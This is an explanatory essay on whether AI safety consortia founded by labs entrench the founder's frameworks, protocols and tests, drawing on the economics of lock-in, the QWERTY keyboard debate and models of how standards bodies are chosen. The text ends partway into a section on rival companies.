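# Whether AI safety consortia founded by labs entrench the founder's technical choices

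## What a lab-founded safety consortium is and what it could entrench

An AI safety consortium is a group of organisations, mostly companies, that jointly write guidance, tests or tools for making AI systems safe or secure. Some consortia start from a framework that one AI developer, or "lab", had already written for itself. Google, for example, announced the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024 with thirteen other members, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024), written by two of Google's security executives, presents it as the forum that would help put Google's own Secure AI Framework into practice.

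A consortium's founder is the company whose framework or design the group starts from, and the base text is the document or code the group starts editing. A base text contains technical choices, which are decisions about structure or method that could have gone differently, such as how to divide an AI system into parts. It also contains a threat model, which is a view of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and which harms count. A security team that thinks first of thieves copying a model would write a different document from a team that starts with models that deceive their own developers. The worry is that once dozens of companies work from the founder's version, its choices stay in place for all of them, whether good or bad.

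### Consortia and their neighbours

Consortia differ from formal standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", and governments widely accept its procedures. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* describes the standards that the European organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing for the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow them will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. No consortium can confer that presumption by itself. Yet the 50 standards experts interviewed for the paper saw consortium guidance and formal standards as overlapping, and gave the overlap as one reason few companies adopt the formal standards. A consortium's guidance can therefore become the standard companies follow in practice without going through a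 formal body.

An open-source foundation looks after software. For example, the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to house three projects for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Its members mainly maintain code, whereas a safety consortium mainly writes guidance.

Voluntary pledges need no standing organisation. In 2026, the White House and several leading AI companies released one such set, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as charting a path toward a self-regulation standard. Signing a pledge commits a company to certain conduct but does not by itself give it a vote on a text that others will keep editing.

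Real organisations mix these types. The Coalition for Secure AI has a consortium's membership, but it operates under OASIS Open, an older standards body, and publishes under open-source licences.

### What a founder can contribute

How much a founder could entrench depends on what it contributes. A vocabulary of risks constrains members least. Google's framework names 15 risks and places each within a four-part breakdown of an AI system (data, infrastructure, model and application), according to Google Cloud. A company that adopts the vocabulary agrees to sort its own problems under those headings but need not change its products. The headings still matter because reviewers can easily leave out a problem that has none. The Coalition for Secure AI's *CoSAI Charter* (2024) draws this kind of boundary, including model theft and training data poisoning in the project's scope but excluding bias,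 misinformation and malware generation.

A control is a safeguard, such as restricting access to training data or filtering user input. Members that adopt another company's list of controls commit engineers' time to implementing them and may have to keep evidence for an auditor, even where a different safeguard would have dealt with the same risk in their own systems.

Capability thresholds can affect whether a company releases a product. Developers set them in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that name dangerous capabilities, the levels at which they matter, and the safeguards required at those levels. A company that adopts another's thresholds commits to testing for the same capabilities and adding the agreed safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. It also accepts the other company's judgement about which dangers warrant a threshold.

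Companies commit to a protocol or reference code by building it into their software. The leading case is the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, which Anthropic released in November 2024. A year later it had more than 10,000 published servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). A company that builds on the protocol must send and read messages in its format. If the company later drops the protocol, it must rewrite code and loses its connection to everyone still using it.

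The protocol's design has security consequences. Nalley (2026) explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that it lets clients and servers connect without registering with each other first. This removes a check that older systems relied on, and malicious actors can trick users into granting access. Everyone who adopted the protocol took on this problem along with the message format, though the maintainers are working on remedies.

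The last kind of contribution is a test. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. A member that adopts a test accepts its writer's definition of failure and lets outsiders compare the scores. The member also then has a reason to keep the test unchanged, because results from a new version can't be compared with last year's.

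### The main AI bodies

The Coalition for Secure AI has one founder in the sense used here, because Google wrote the Secure AI Framework and donated data from it, including a map of risks, in September 2025 (OASIS Open, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), each paying sponsor may appoint one voting member to the governing board, which also includes one or more technical experts. Contributors grant open licences to their work, and OASIS controls which trademarks the project may use.

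Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. It draws on its members' own safety policies and publishes technical reports under its own name. Member fees fund it and a board of member representatives oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

The Agentic AI Foundation also has several founders. Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol, Block gave it an agent framework called goose, and OpenAI gave it AGENTS.md, a format for instructing coding agents. The projects are now under the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page lists a guaranteed, voting board seat at $350,000 a year, with a limit of eight. Members in cheaper tiers share seats or have none.

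NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to build an "open defense stack for agents" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*). The Linux Foundation hosts it. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites comments on a first draft of a scheme for pooling reports of AI incidents, but does not name the draft's author or give any voting rules.

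Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are jointly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The body had no public base text or voting rules that month, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors.

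Three founding companies that share a threat model can entrench it for a fourth company as effectively as a single founder could. But having several founders makes it harder for any one of them to get its own architecture adopted over the others' objections.

### The entrenchment argument

The case for worry has five premises.

1. **The founder's text becomes the base text.** A group that wants results soon has good reason to start from a document that exists, and editing a draft is easier than replacing its structure. Google describes the Coalition for Secure AI on its own website as "Expanding SAIF with industry allies", SAIF being its framework. The Coalition's charter, by contrast, treats the framework as "separate" and leaves any contribution to Google's discretion. Google made its donation fourteen months after the launch.

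2. **The rules let the founder protect it.** Protection can take the form of a veto, a chair, or a clause about scope. Under OASIS Open's rules, a governing board may clarify or narrow a project's scope of work after its formation but may not widen it, so the members who write the charter settle the outer limit for everyone who joins later. The same rules give no founder a veto. Approval of a specification takes a "special majority", which OASIS Open's *Special Majority* defines as at least two thirds voting yes and no more than a quarter voting no. On a board of ten, a founder would need two allies to block a change. The Model Context Protocol concentrates power more: under its Model Context Protocol governance rules, only the lead maintainers can propose amendments to those rules, and two thirds of the core maintainers must then agree.

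3. **Leaving becomes costly.** Members train staff in the founder's terms, write policies around its controls and build software to its protocol. All of this is switching cost, the money or effort a user must spend or lose to leave one standard for another. The cost is plain enough for a protocol with thousands of servers. For a list of 15 risks it may be a few weeks of rewriting.

4. **The founder's choices fit the founder better than others.** A company writes a framework around the systems it runs. Google Cloud (2025) tells customers that they get some of the safeguards in Google's framework "out of the box", with nothing further to configure. A rival has to work out which of its own products correspond to which control. This establishes a head start for Google, though it leaves open how much the matching costs anyone else.

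5. **Auditors and lawmakers copy the result.** An auditor needs a checklist and a regulator needs a text to cite, and both save time by taking one that the industry already uses. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the British government institute's plan to work with developers on best practice "that could later inform formal technical standards". Where a law then refers to such a standard, a company can no longer leave just by quitting the consortium.

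If the third premise is false, unhappy members leave. If the fourth is false, the text may persist but does little harm, like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. The fifth extends the effect to companies that never joined, and a consortium's own members have the least control over it. The argument is also stronger for some contributions than for others. A protocol easily satisfies the third premise, while regulators are more likely to use thresholds and controls.

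### The opposing case

Defenders of these bodies first argue that they reduce the waste caused by inconsistent standards. The Coalition's charter describes developers grappling with "a patchwork of guidelines and standards which are often inconsistent and siloed". Two companies that use different names for the same attack will struggle to pool their reports of it. Even a mediocre shared vocabulary solves that problem, and a group that adopts an existing draft can have one this year. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* noted at the Coalition's launch that many participants had already developed their own standards for securing AI or were working on them. Such companies have the expertise to challenge Google's text and can fall back on their own work if they lose.

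Members can also change what the founder donated. The Model Context Protocol began as an internal Anthropic project, but by April 2026 its maintainers included employees of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board, points to a January 2026 extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together, partly from OpenAI's software kit, so a competitor's design entered the founder's protocol within two months of the donation. Nalley credits the neutral foundation for the collaboration, but he has an interest in saying so, and the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog that "For MCP little changes" after the move.

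Safety standards also may not trap anyone the way railway gauges or telephone networks do. Roberts and Ziosi observe that AI companies have needed relatively little technical interoperability with one another, except for open-source models. If two developers classify risks differently, both their products still work. The success of the Model Context Protocol is an important exception, but most of what safety consortia write is guidance.

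Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would add that critics compare consortia with an unattainable ideal. They accept that industry can capture private standard-setting, but argue that good institutional design and government support can keep that danger manageable. One real alternative to a consortium is a standard that a single firm sets through the market. Their example is CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running computations on its chips, which became nearly indispensable for training advanced models without a vote by any committee of users. They note that even CUDA's hold may be loosening, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek bypassed it for some functions.

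Finally, members who leave can keep using the text under open licences. The Coalition publishes its documents under a Creative Commons licence and its code under the Apache licence, and both allow copying and changes. Members of an OASIS governing board also promise not to assert patents against those who follow a specification the board approves. A dissatisfied group could therefore make a fork, a separate version developed from the same material without the original body's consent. But the other members, and the auditors who learned the original, might not follow. That may be enough to defeat a fork of a protocol. With a list of risks, the dissenters can publish a crosswalk, a table matching their entries to the old ones, and keep working with everyone who stayed.

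## When a persistent standard counts as lock-in

A company that leaves a shared framework has to retrain staff and rewrite policies. If its auditors, customers and partners all work from the old framework, it also loses the convenience of matching them. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more others use it.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, traced network effects to several sources. A telephone is worth more when more people own one, a popular computer attracts more software, and a mechanic is easier to find for a common make of car. Auditors who already know a framework are like those mechanics. Losing the network benefit adds to a company's switching cost. In their survey of research on switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer observe that both bind customers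 to a supplier when its products are incompatible with others. It therefore matters how incompatible two risk lists are.

A standard is locked in when it persists because switching is difficult, even though its users would choose another if they could start again together. Persistence alone doesn't establish this. A framework that lasts twenty years may be locked in, but it may also be the best one available, no worse than its rivals, or so slightly worse that switching isn't worth the trouble.

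### How an early lead can decide the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of how a standard becomes locked in. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed that early chance events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the efficient one. He had worked out the mechanics in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

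Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Each user chooses once and keeps the choice. Half of them prefer A on its merits and half prefer B, but all of them also gain from each earlier adopter of whatever they pick. Take a user who prefers B. It values A at *a* and B at *b* before counting anyone else, and gains *s* from each fellow adopter. If *x* users already have A and *y* have B, it takes A when

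*a* + *sx* > *b* + *sy*, which is the same as *x* − *y* > *d*/*s*, where *d* = *b* − *a*.

In words, the user gives up its favourite once A's lead exceeds its preference for B divided by the gain from each fellow adopter.

Suppose that companies are choosing between two AI risk taxonomies, A from a consortium's founder and B from a rival. To a company that prefers B, B is worth 30 days of staff time a year and A is worth 20, so *d* is 10. Each earlier adopter of a taxonomy saves the company 2 more days if it chooses the same one, because it can reuse that adopter's incident reports and templates. The threshold is therefore a lead of 10/2, or 5, adopters. With eight companies on A and three on B, each taxonomy is worth 36 days. If one more company adopts A, A is worth 38 days and B is still worth 36, so the company chooses A even though it thinks B is better. Every later company also chooses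 A, which increases A's lead.

If the companies that prefer A have the same numbers in reverse, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival, until one side is six ahead. Arthur proved that one side eventually reaches that lead. If the two taxonomies start level, each has an even chance of winning. A founder that signs up two partners before anyone else chooses starts three ahead, which raises its taxonomy's chance to 75 percent. With five partners it starts six ahead, so B has already lost when the first outsider arrives.

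The winning technology can also be worse for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A gives its first adopter a return of 10 and technology B gives 4, but B's return rises faster with use and overtakes A's once enough people have adopted B. Each newcomer compares the current returns and chooses A, so no one adopts B. A small subsidy for B would not help, because A's advantage keeps growing.

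Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, persistent critics of this literature, argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that the example leaves out the people who would fix the problem. They point out that if someone owned B, the owner could pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. With 100 adopters, they calculate, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and B's owner up to 2,090, so B would win the bidding. This reply works less well for a taxonomy under an open licence, because nobody can charge the later users and whoever pays the early ones needs some other reason to do it.

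Arthur's assumptions also fit AI companies imperfectly. The users in his model never revise their choice, while a company can revisit its list of risks every year. The result depends heavily on *s*. If each fellow adopter saves a company only a tenth of a day, A's lead must exceed 100 companies before anyone abandons B, which can't happen in an industry with fewer than 100 companies. Arthur also noted that both technologies can survive if the gains from extra adopters level off.

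### Why a group may stay with a standard that all its members would leave

In the example above, half the companies liked A to begin with. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied a stranger possibility, which they called excess inertia, in which a group keeps a standard that none of its members wants.

Lock-in can occur even when every company would be better off if all of them switched. For example, ten companies all use taxonomy A, which is worth 20 days to each of them, while B is worth 30. Either taxonomy is worth 2 more days to a company for each other company using it. Each company therefore gets 38 days of value with everyone on A and would get 48 with everyone on B. But the first company to switch gets only 30, a loss of 8. The second loses 4, the third breaks even, and each later one gains, so every company would rather wait until three others have switched.

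In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) attributed companies' failure to leave a standard they would all prefer to replace to uncertainty about one another's preferences. If every company knows that the others also want to switch, the first can move, confident that the rest will follow. If they are unsure, each may wait for another to start. Talking solves the problem when their interests coincide but can increase inertia when they differ. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied transitions that take time. Early movers bear most of the temporary disadvantage of incompatibility, which discourages them from moving. New users may also make the opposite mistake, which the 1986 paper calls excess momentum, by rushing to a new standard and stranding those who invested in the old one.

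Members of a consortium can talk to each other and vote to change the text for everyone on the same day, so no member loses by switching first. Excess inertia therefore explains the behaviour of separate companies better than that of a consortium whose voting works. If every member except the founder wanted a different taxonomy and the text still didn't change, the obvious thing to check would be the consortium's voting rules.

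Laboratory evidence on whether groups escape bad standards is mixed. In experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, people choosing between two trading platforms "never got stuck on an inferior platform", even one with a large head start, according to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with Norwegian business students in markets of four, in *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014). Only one platform was open for the first five rounds, and the students chose freely for the next ten. When the worse platform had the head start, more than 80 percent still ended up on the better one.

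Heggedal and Helland then changed a single payoff, so that a player on the worse platform with both potential trading partners and no competitor earned 24 points instead of 13. No stable outcome of the game includes that situation, so standard theory predicts no effect. Yet players chose the better platform less than 30 percent of the time in the last ten rounds. Giving the worse platform a head start also made later coordination on the better one less likely. Markets of four students are very different from an industry, but the result undercuts any general claim that groups settle on the better standard.

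### The typewriter dispute

The most famous alleged case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economic historian Paul David, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop his typewriter's metal bars from jamming, and the Remington company took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 such machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters that didn't jam in this way, some with more sensible layouts. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

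David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, attributed QWERTY's persistence to three conditions that came with touch typing. A typist's skill had to match the machine, which he called technical interrelatedness. The whole system's cost per user fell as more people learned it, an economy of scale. Switching layouts was expensive for typists, so their investment in learning one was hard to reverse. Manufacturers could easily rearrange their keys, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence that a better one existed, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

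Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), their shorter version of the case in Reason magazine, describes the Navy report they tracked down. Fourteen typists had gone from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on Dvorak's keyboard, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY had improved by only 28 percent. But the experimenters had measured the groups differently, averaging the QWERTY group's first four tests to get a starting speed, which cut its measured gain almost in half. Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own test, reported that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had conducted the Navy experiment himself.

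Strong's 1950s test for the US General Services Administration gave the opposite result. Ten typists practiced on the new keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of matching skill who were also getting extra training.

Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about Dvorak's keyboard. Strong's study is better at showing whether working typists should switch than what beginners should have learned in 1890, but the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite also found little or no advantage for Dvorak. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, went further and found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. David's mechanism may still explain why the industry settled on a single keyboard,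 but he didn't establish that anyone was worse off as a result. A critic of Google's framework would likewise need evidence that other categories would have caught more problems, in addition to evidence that everyone uses Google's.

A standard with a head start doesn't always win, either. Sony had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in 1977. VHS used a bigger cassette, which could hold a longer recording. Within months it was outselling Sony's Betamax, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it, as Liebowitz and Margolis recount. Buyers could see that a four-hour tape was better than a two-hour one, but the advantage of one risk taxonomy over another is much harder to see.

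### Which kind of persistence justifies a complaint

Economists use "path dependence" for any process in which early choices affect what is possible later. Liebowitz and Margolis divide it into three degrees, according to whether the early choice did harm and whether anyone could have avoided the harm.

In first-degree path dependence, the choice lasts but does no harm. A founder might divide AI systems into four parts where five would have worked just as well. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. A taxonomy written before AI agents were common might have no category for what they do. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better arrangement that was within reach, either at the start or later, but didn't adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an outcome "remediable" and argue that the record contains no convincing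 examples.

Only a remediable mistake supports a complaint against a founder. Even then, the founder may not be to blame, because excess inertia can trap a group even when nobody resists change. A harmless mistake can become remediable with time. Once members notice that the standard has no heading for agents and have a workable draft of one, the founder's original ignorance no longer excuses leaving it out.

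The remediability test is strict because Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising a change. If moving everybody to a better standard costs more than it gains, they see no error to correct. That is reasonable for keyboards, where the cost is the time people take to retrain. In a consortium, part of the cost may come from rules that the founder helped to write. If a charter puts a topic out of scope, adding it is costly because somebody chose to make it so. Treating that cost as unavoidable would excuse the founder for its own decision. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge something close to this in a footnote, citing the economist Oliver Williamson's observation that parties to a political bargain may deliberately make it costly to alter.

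The test also depends on what people know, which a successful standard can limit. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. If nobody tries a technology, its merits stay unknown, even if it is better. A central planner would pay for some experiments with it, but individual users have little reason to. If every AI company adopts the same controls, nobody gathers evidence about the alternatives, so the fact that nobody knew of a better one is a weak defence of the controls.

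A safety framework also affects people who don't use it. It might suit every company that follows it and still leave the public exposed to a danger it omits. No company would want to abandon it, so this would not be lock-in as defined above. It could still count as remediable path dependence, because Liebowitz and Margolis compare total benefits to society rather than benefits to users alone.

David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics assume. Someone can accept that a founder's early choices matter without having to support a government choosing the framework instead.

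### From keyboards to risk lists

A safety framework has network effects mainly when companies exchange or compare something, because their risk lists don't need to match otherwise. Telephones, by contrast, must follow the same signalling rules to connect any call.

Shared incident data is the clearest example, because companies can easily pool their reports only if they use the same headings. Each new contributor makes the pool more useful, much as in Arthur's model.

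The benefit of training more auditors, by contrast, levels off. A company wants enough auditors who know its framework to get competing quotes, but the five-hundredth adds little. Arthur found that two technologies can coexist when gains level off in this way.

Procurement forms can create stronger pressure. A bank that organises its supplier questionnaire around one taxonomy gives every supplier a reason to learn it, and a supplier with hundreds of customers saves a lot of work if those customers all use the same form. One very large buyer could produce the same result, but the cause would then be the buyer's power rather than a network effect.

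Finally, security tools such as scanners and dashboards label their findings with entries from a framework, and their makers have good reason to support the most popular one first. A company with an unusual taxonomy would have to relabel the findings itself.

A crosswalk between two frameworks weakens all four effects. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways to make products compatible: leaving each user to choose, negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or "multi-homing" (using more than one standard at once). A crosswalk is a converter for documents, and the Coalition for Secure AI's Risk Map already includes some crosswalks.

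A small extension of Arthur's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a crosswalk can help. Suppose the crosswalk lets users of each taxonomy keep a share *c* of the benefit from companies on the other one. The lead at which a B-preferring company chooses A anyway then rises from *d*/*s* to *d*/((1 − *c*)*s*). With the earlier numbers and a crosswalk that preserves 80 percent of the benefit, the threshold rises from 5 companies to 25. The ten unhappy companies are also no longer trapped, because a company that moves alone to B now gets 44.4 days of value instead of 30, compared with 38 if it stays. Even if the crosswalk preserves only half the benefit, the company gets 39 days by moving, slightly more than by staying, before any one-off cost of moving.

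A crosswalk between two frameworks works only for entries that have a counterpart in both. If the founder's taxonomy has no heading for models that deceive their developers, reports filed under that heading in another taxonomy can't be converted. Tests and capability thresholds are harder to convert than headings, because a company that measured one capability can't translate the score into a result for another. Someone also has to update the crosswalk whenever either framework changes. The economics of lock-in therefore gives more reason to worry about a founder's protocol, tests and omissions than about its names for common risks.

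### A test for entrenchment

Four questions determine whether a founder's choice is entrenched or has merely lasted. QWERTY is an example of a case that looks strong on three of them but still doesn't count as entrenchment.

| Question | Evidence to look for | QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| Which choice persisted? | A specific category, control or limit on scope that appears in both the founder's draft and the current text | The order of the letter keys |
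| Who tried to change it? | Proposals, votes and rival versions, and who opposed them | Rival manufacturers from the 1880s, then Dvorak from the 1930s |
| What would leaving cost? | Staff time and one-off expenses, plus any network benefit that a crosswalk can't preserve | More than 100 hours of retraining per typist in Strong's experiment |
| Did anyone know of a better alternative? | Tests or incidents in which another approach did better, and the date when members learned of them | No reliable evidence of one |

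The complaint that a founder locked in a technical choice needs evidence of four things: the choice survived an attempt to change it, members knew of a better alternative, objectors stayed because leaving was too difficult, and the founder or a rule it wrote defeated the attempt. Difficulty in leaving would also make hold-up possible, in which a founder demands better terms after others have invested, but a standard can be locked in without hold-up.

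Lock-in is hardest to judge when nobody has tried to change the standard. Members may be content with the founder's choice, or they may think a proposal would be a waste of time. The best people to ask are those at companies that left the consortium or declined to join, since they have less reason to hold back criticism.

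## Why a founder shares its framework and how it chooses the host

A company that donates its safety framework to a consortium instead of keeping it private lets competitors use work they didn't pay for, and they may then vote to change it. Founders' reasons for sharing a framework despite this affect what they donate and which organisation they ask to host it.

### What a founder gains

The most obvious benefit of sharing a framework is wider adoption. The founder gets the network effects of a popular framework without having to learn anyone else's terms, and corrections from engineers it doesn't pay.

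Sharing its framework can make it cheaper for the founder to show that its own products are safe. If customers build their supplier questionnaires around the framework's categories, the founder can answer them from documents it already has. The Linux Foundation makes a related argument for its Appia Foundation, a project that writes specifications for assessing AI systems. Once a supplier shows that it meets the relevant specifications, companies that build on its product can reuse the evidence instead of repeating the assessment. All participants save money, but a company whose paperwork already matches the specification saves the most.

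A founder may also sell a complement, a product people use alongside the free one. NVIDIA gives away security tools for AI agents and sells chips that agents run on. If the tools make companies more willing to use agents, NVIDIA can sell more chips, whichever company's model runs on them. The NVIDIA-led Open Secure AI Alliance argues that widely available models extend rivalry to "chips, applications, and services". NVIDIA would benefit from a larger chip market, though more rivalry in chips would hurt it.

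The chance to influence regulation also gives a founder a reason to share its framework. The alliance invites new members to "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators". If a regulator adopts a company's existing practice as the legal minimum, competitors have to change their practices while that company does not.

Founders also depend on other companies' security. A large AI developer uses software from many suppliers, and an attacker who breaks into one may also get into the developer's systems. Giving those suppliers a good framework is cheaper than inspecting each of them.

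Finally, some at the founding company may want to prevent harm. An accident with a powerful AI system could hurt people who never bought the product, so a useful safeguard does more good if competitors have it too. This motive overlaps with self-interest, because an accident at one lab could expose all labs to public anger and new laws.

Situations where these motives lead to different behaviour are better evidence than a press release, since a company would announce the donation in the same words whatever its reasons. A founder that mainly wants to sell complements will resist changes that make competitors' products work equally well with the framework. One that wants to save on compliance will oppose amendments that force it to redo its paperwork, even if they cost everyone else very little. One that seeks legal influence will probably lose interest once lawmakers choose another text.

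A public-spirited founder would probably accept amendments that raise its own costs, publish its own failures, and keep paying for the work after someone else's design replaces its own. This behavior wouldn't prove good motives, because a patient company might accept small losses to earn a reputation for fairness. A founder's security engineers and sales executives may also support the same donation for different reasons. Good motives don't rule out entrenchment either, since a sincere founder can be wrong about the main threat.

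### How a founder picks a host

A founder that decides to share its framework needs a host organisation to look after it and lend it credibility. Lerner and Tirole analysed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006). Forum shopping is a legal term for bringing a case in whichever court is likely to be most sympathetic. A founder can similarly look for a sympathetic host, but users know how sympathetic the host is and won't be persuaded by its approval if it approves everything.

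The model has three stages:

1. The founder chooses a host and decides what to concede to users, such as a free licence to its patents.
2. The host examines the proposal, discovers something about its quality that outsiders can't see, and either endorses it or doesn't.
3. Users decide whether to adopt it.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version of the mathematics. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with Arthur's model, a user's benefit from adopting the proposal is *k* + *h* + *g*. Here *k* is what everyone knows about its merits compared with the user's best alternative, *h* is its hidden quality, and *g* is the value of what the founder gives up for users. The founder's profit, *P*, falls as *g* rises. The host endorses the proposal when

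*k* + *h* + *g* + *wP* ≥ 0,

where *w* is the weight it puts on the founder's profit. A host with a *w* of zero cares only about users, while a host with a high *w* will endorse something slightly bad for users if the founder gains enough from it. Users can't see *h*, but they can work out the average *h* of the proposals that a given host would endorse. They adopt if that average, plus *k* and *g*, is at least zero.

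For example, suppose a proposal looks slightly worse than what users already have, so *k* is −2. Its hidden quality, *h*, is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and the founder concedes nothing. If the host endorses every proposal, the average *h* is zero and users decline. If the host rejects every proposal with an *h* below −6, the average *h* of those it endorses is 2, just enough to offset the −2. The founder wants exactly this host, because a more lenient one wouldn't persuade users and a stricter one would only increase the risk of rejection, which is already 20 percent.

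A weaker proposal, with a *k* of −6, needs a host that rejects everything with an *h* below 2. The proposal's chance of endorsement is only 40 percent.

Concessions improve the founder's odds but reduce its profit. The table shows the best choices if profit starts at 10 and falls by half the square of the concession, so each extra unit of concession reduces profit by more than the last.

| Proposal | Concession (*g*) | Host's weight on founder's profit (*w*) | Chance of endorsement | Founder's expected profit |
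|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, no concession | 0 | 0.80 | 80% | 8.0 |
| Stronger, best concession | 1.0 | 0.96 | 90% | 8.6 |
| Weaker, no concession | 0 | 0.40 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Weaker, best concession | 1.6 | 0.64 | 56% | 4.9 |

Either founder can use a friendlier host if it makes a concession, because users then need less persuading. But the founder with the weaker proposal still makes the larger concession and uses the stricter host. Lerner and Tirole proved that, in general, the more attractive a proposal already is, the friendlier its host and the fewer its concessions.

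If the only possible concession is a lower royalty, a founder whose framework is already free has nothing to concede. In the model, it compensates by choosing a host that favours users more strongly. A company with an unpopular free framework should therefore look for a demanding host or give up something other than money, such as control over future versions.

The model implies that the founders with the most popular frameworks choose the hosts least likely to challenge them, even without any deception. This is discouraging for anyone worried about entrenchment. Lerner and Tirole found that regulation couldn't improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation would reduce social welfare for attractive ones. But the basic model counts only effects on the founder and the users, not on the public.

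### Evidence from 59 standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on 59 standards bodies, all but one in electronics, telecommunications or information technology. They collected the rules in force in October 2002 from charters, bylaws, websites, interviews and a survey.

They scored each body's friendliness to founders from zero to four. A body got one point each for being a special interest group, which is often small and invitation-only, having only corporate members, approving standards by simple majority, and being founded after 1995, since practitioners thought newer bodies had more founder-friendly rules. A separate score for concessions, from zero to two, measured whether each body required patent owners to license their patents free or on reasonable terms, and whether it required them to accept binding settlement of disputes.

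Friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. The relationship remained when Chiao and colleagues controlled for the type of technology. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the others. Those with binding dispute settlement averaged 0.4, compared with 1.6 for those without it. Only about five bodies, 9 percent of the sample, had each rule, so these two comparisons are much less reliable than the overall correlation.

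The prediction that better proposals go to friendlier hosts was harder to test, because no database records how good a proposal was. Chiao and colleagues used the maturity of other standards in the same technical area as a proxy for quality, reasoning that users find a proposal more attractive once the area's technical uncertainties are settled. Standards bodies in mature areas were friendlier to founders. But this is weak support, because mature areas may differ in other ways, such as how many lawyers and business executives take part.

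They also found that bodies requiring free licences were less likely than those allowing reasonable fees to make members disclose their patents. That makes sense, because a hidden patent does less damage if its owner has promised not to charge for it.

The sample contains only bodies that had survived until the researchers looked for them. The researchers built it from existing lists and could not check how representative it was. The model also treats the choice of host as a single decision, whereas a real founder can try another host after a rejection.

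The results are also hard to apply to AI because the relationship was clearest in areas with many competing standards bodies. The average body in the sample had about 14 others in its area. In the theory, the pattern can reverse when hosts are scarce, because a friendly host may have to demand large concessions to make its endorsement of a weak proposal believable. AI safety has few established hosts, and the Linux Foundation alone houses both the Agentic AI Foundation and the Open Secure AI Alliance. The friendliness score also distinguishes less well between AI consortia, since they all get the point for a recent founding date.

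### When rivals join and when they fight

A founder can choose a host but can't make its competitors join. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) distinguishes between competing to establish a standard, where each company promotes its own incompatible design, and competing within a shared standard, on things such as price and quality.

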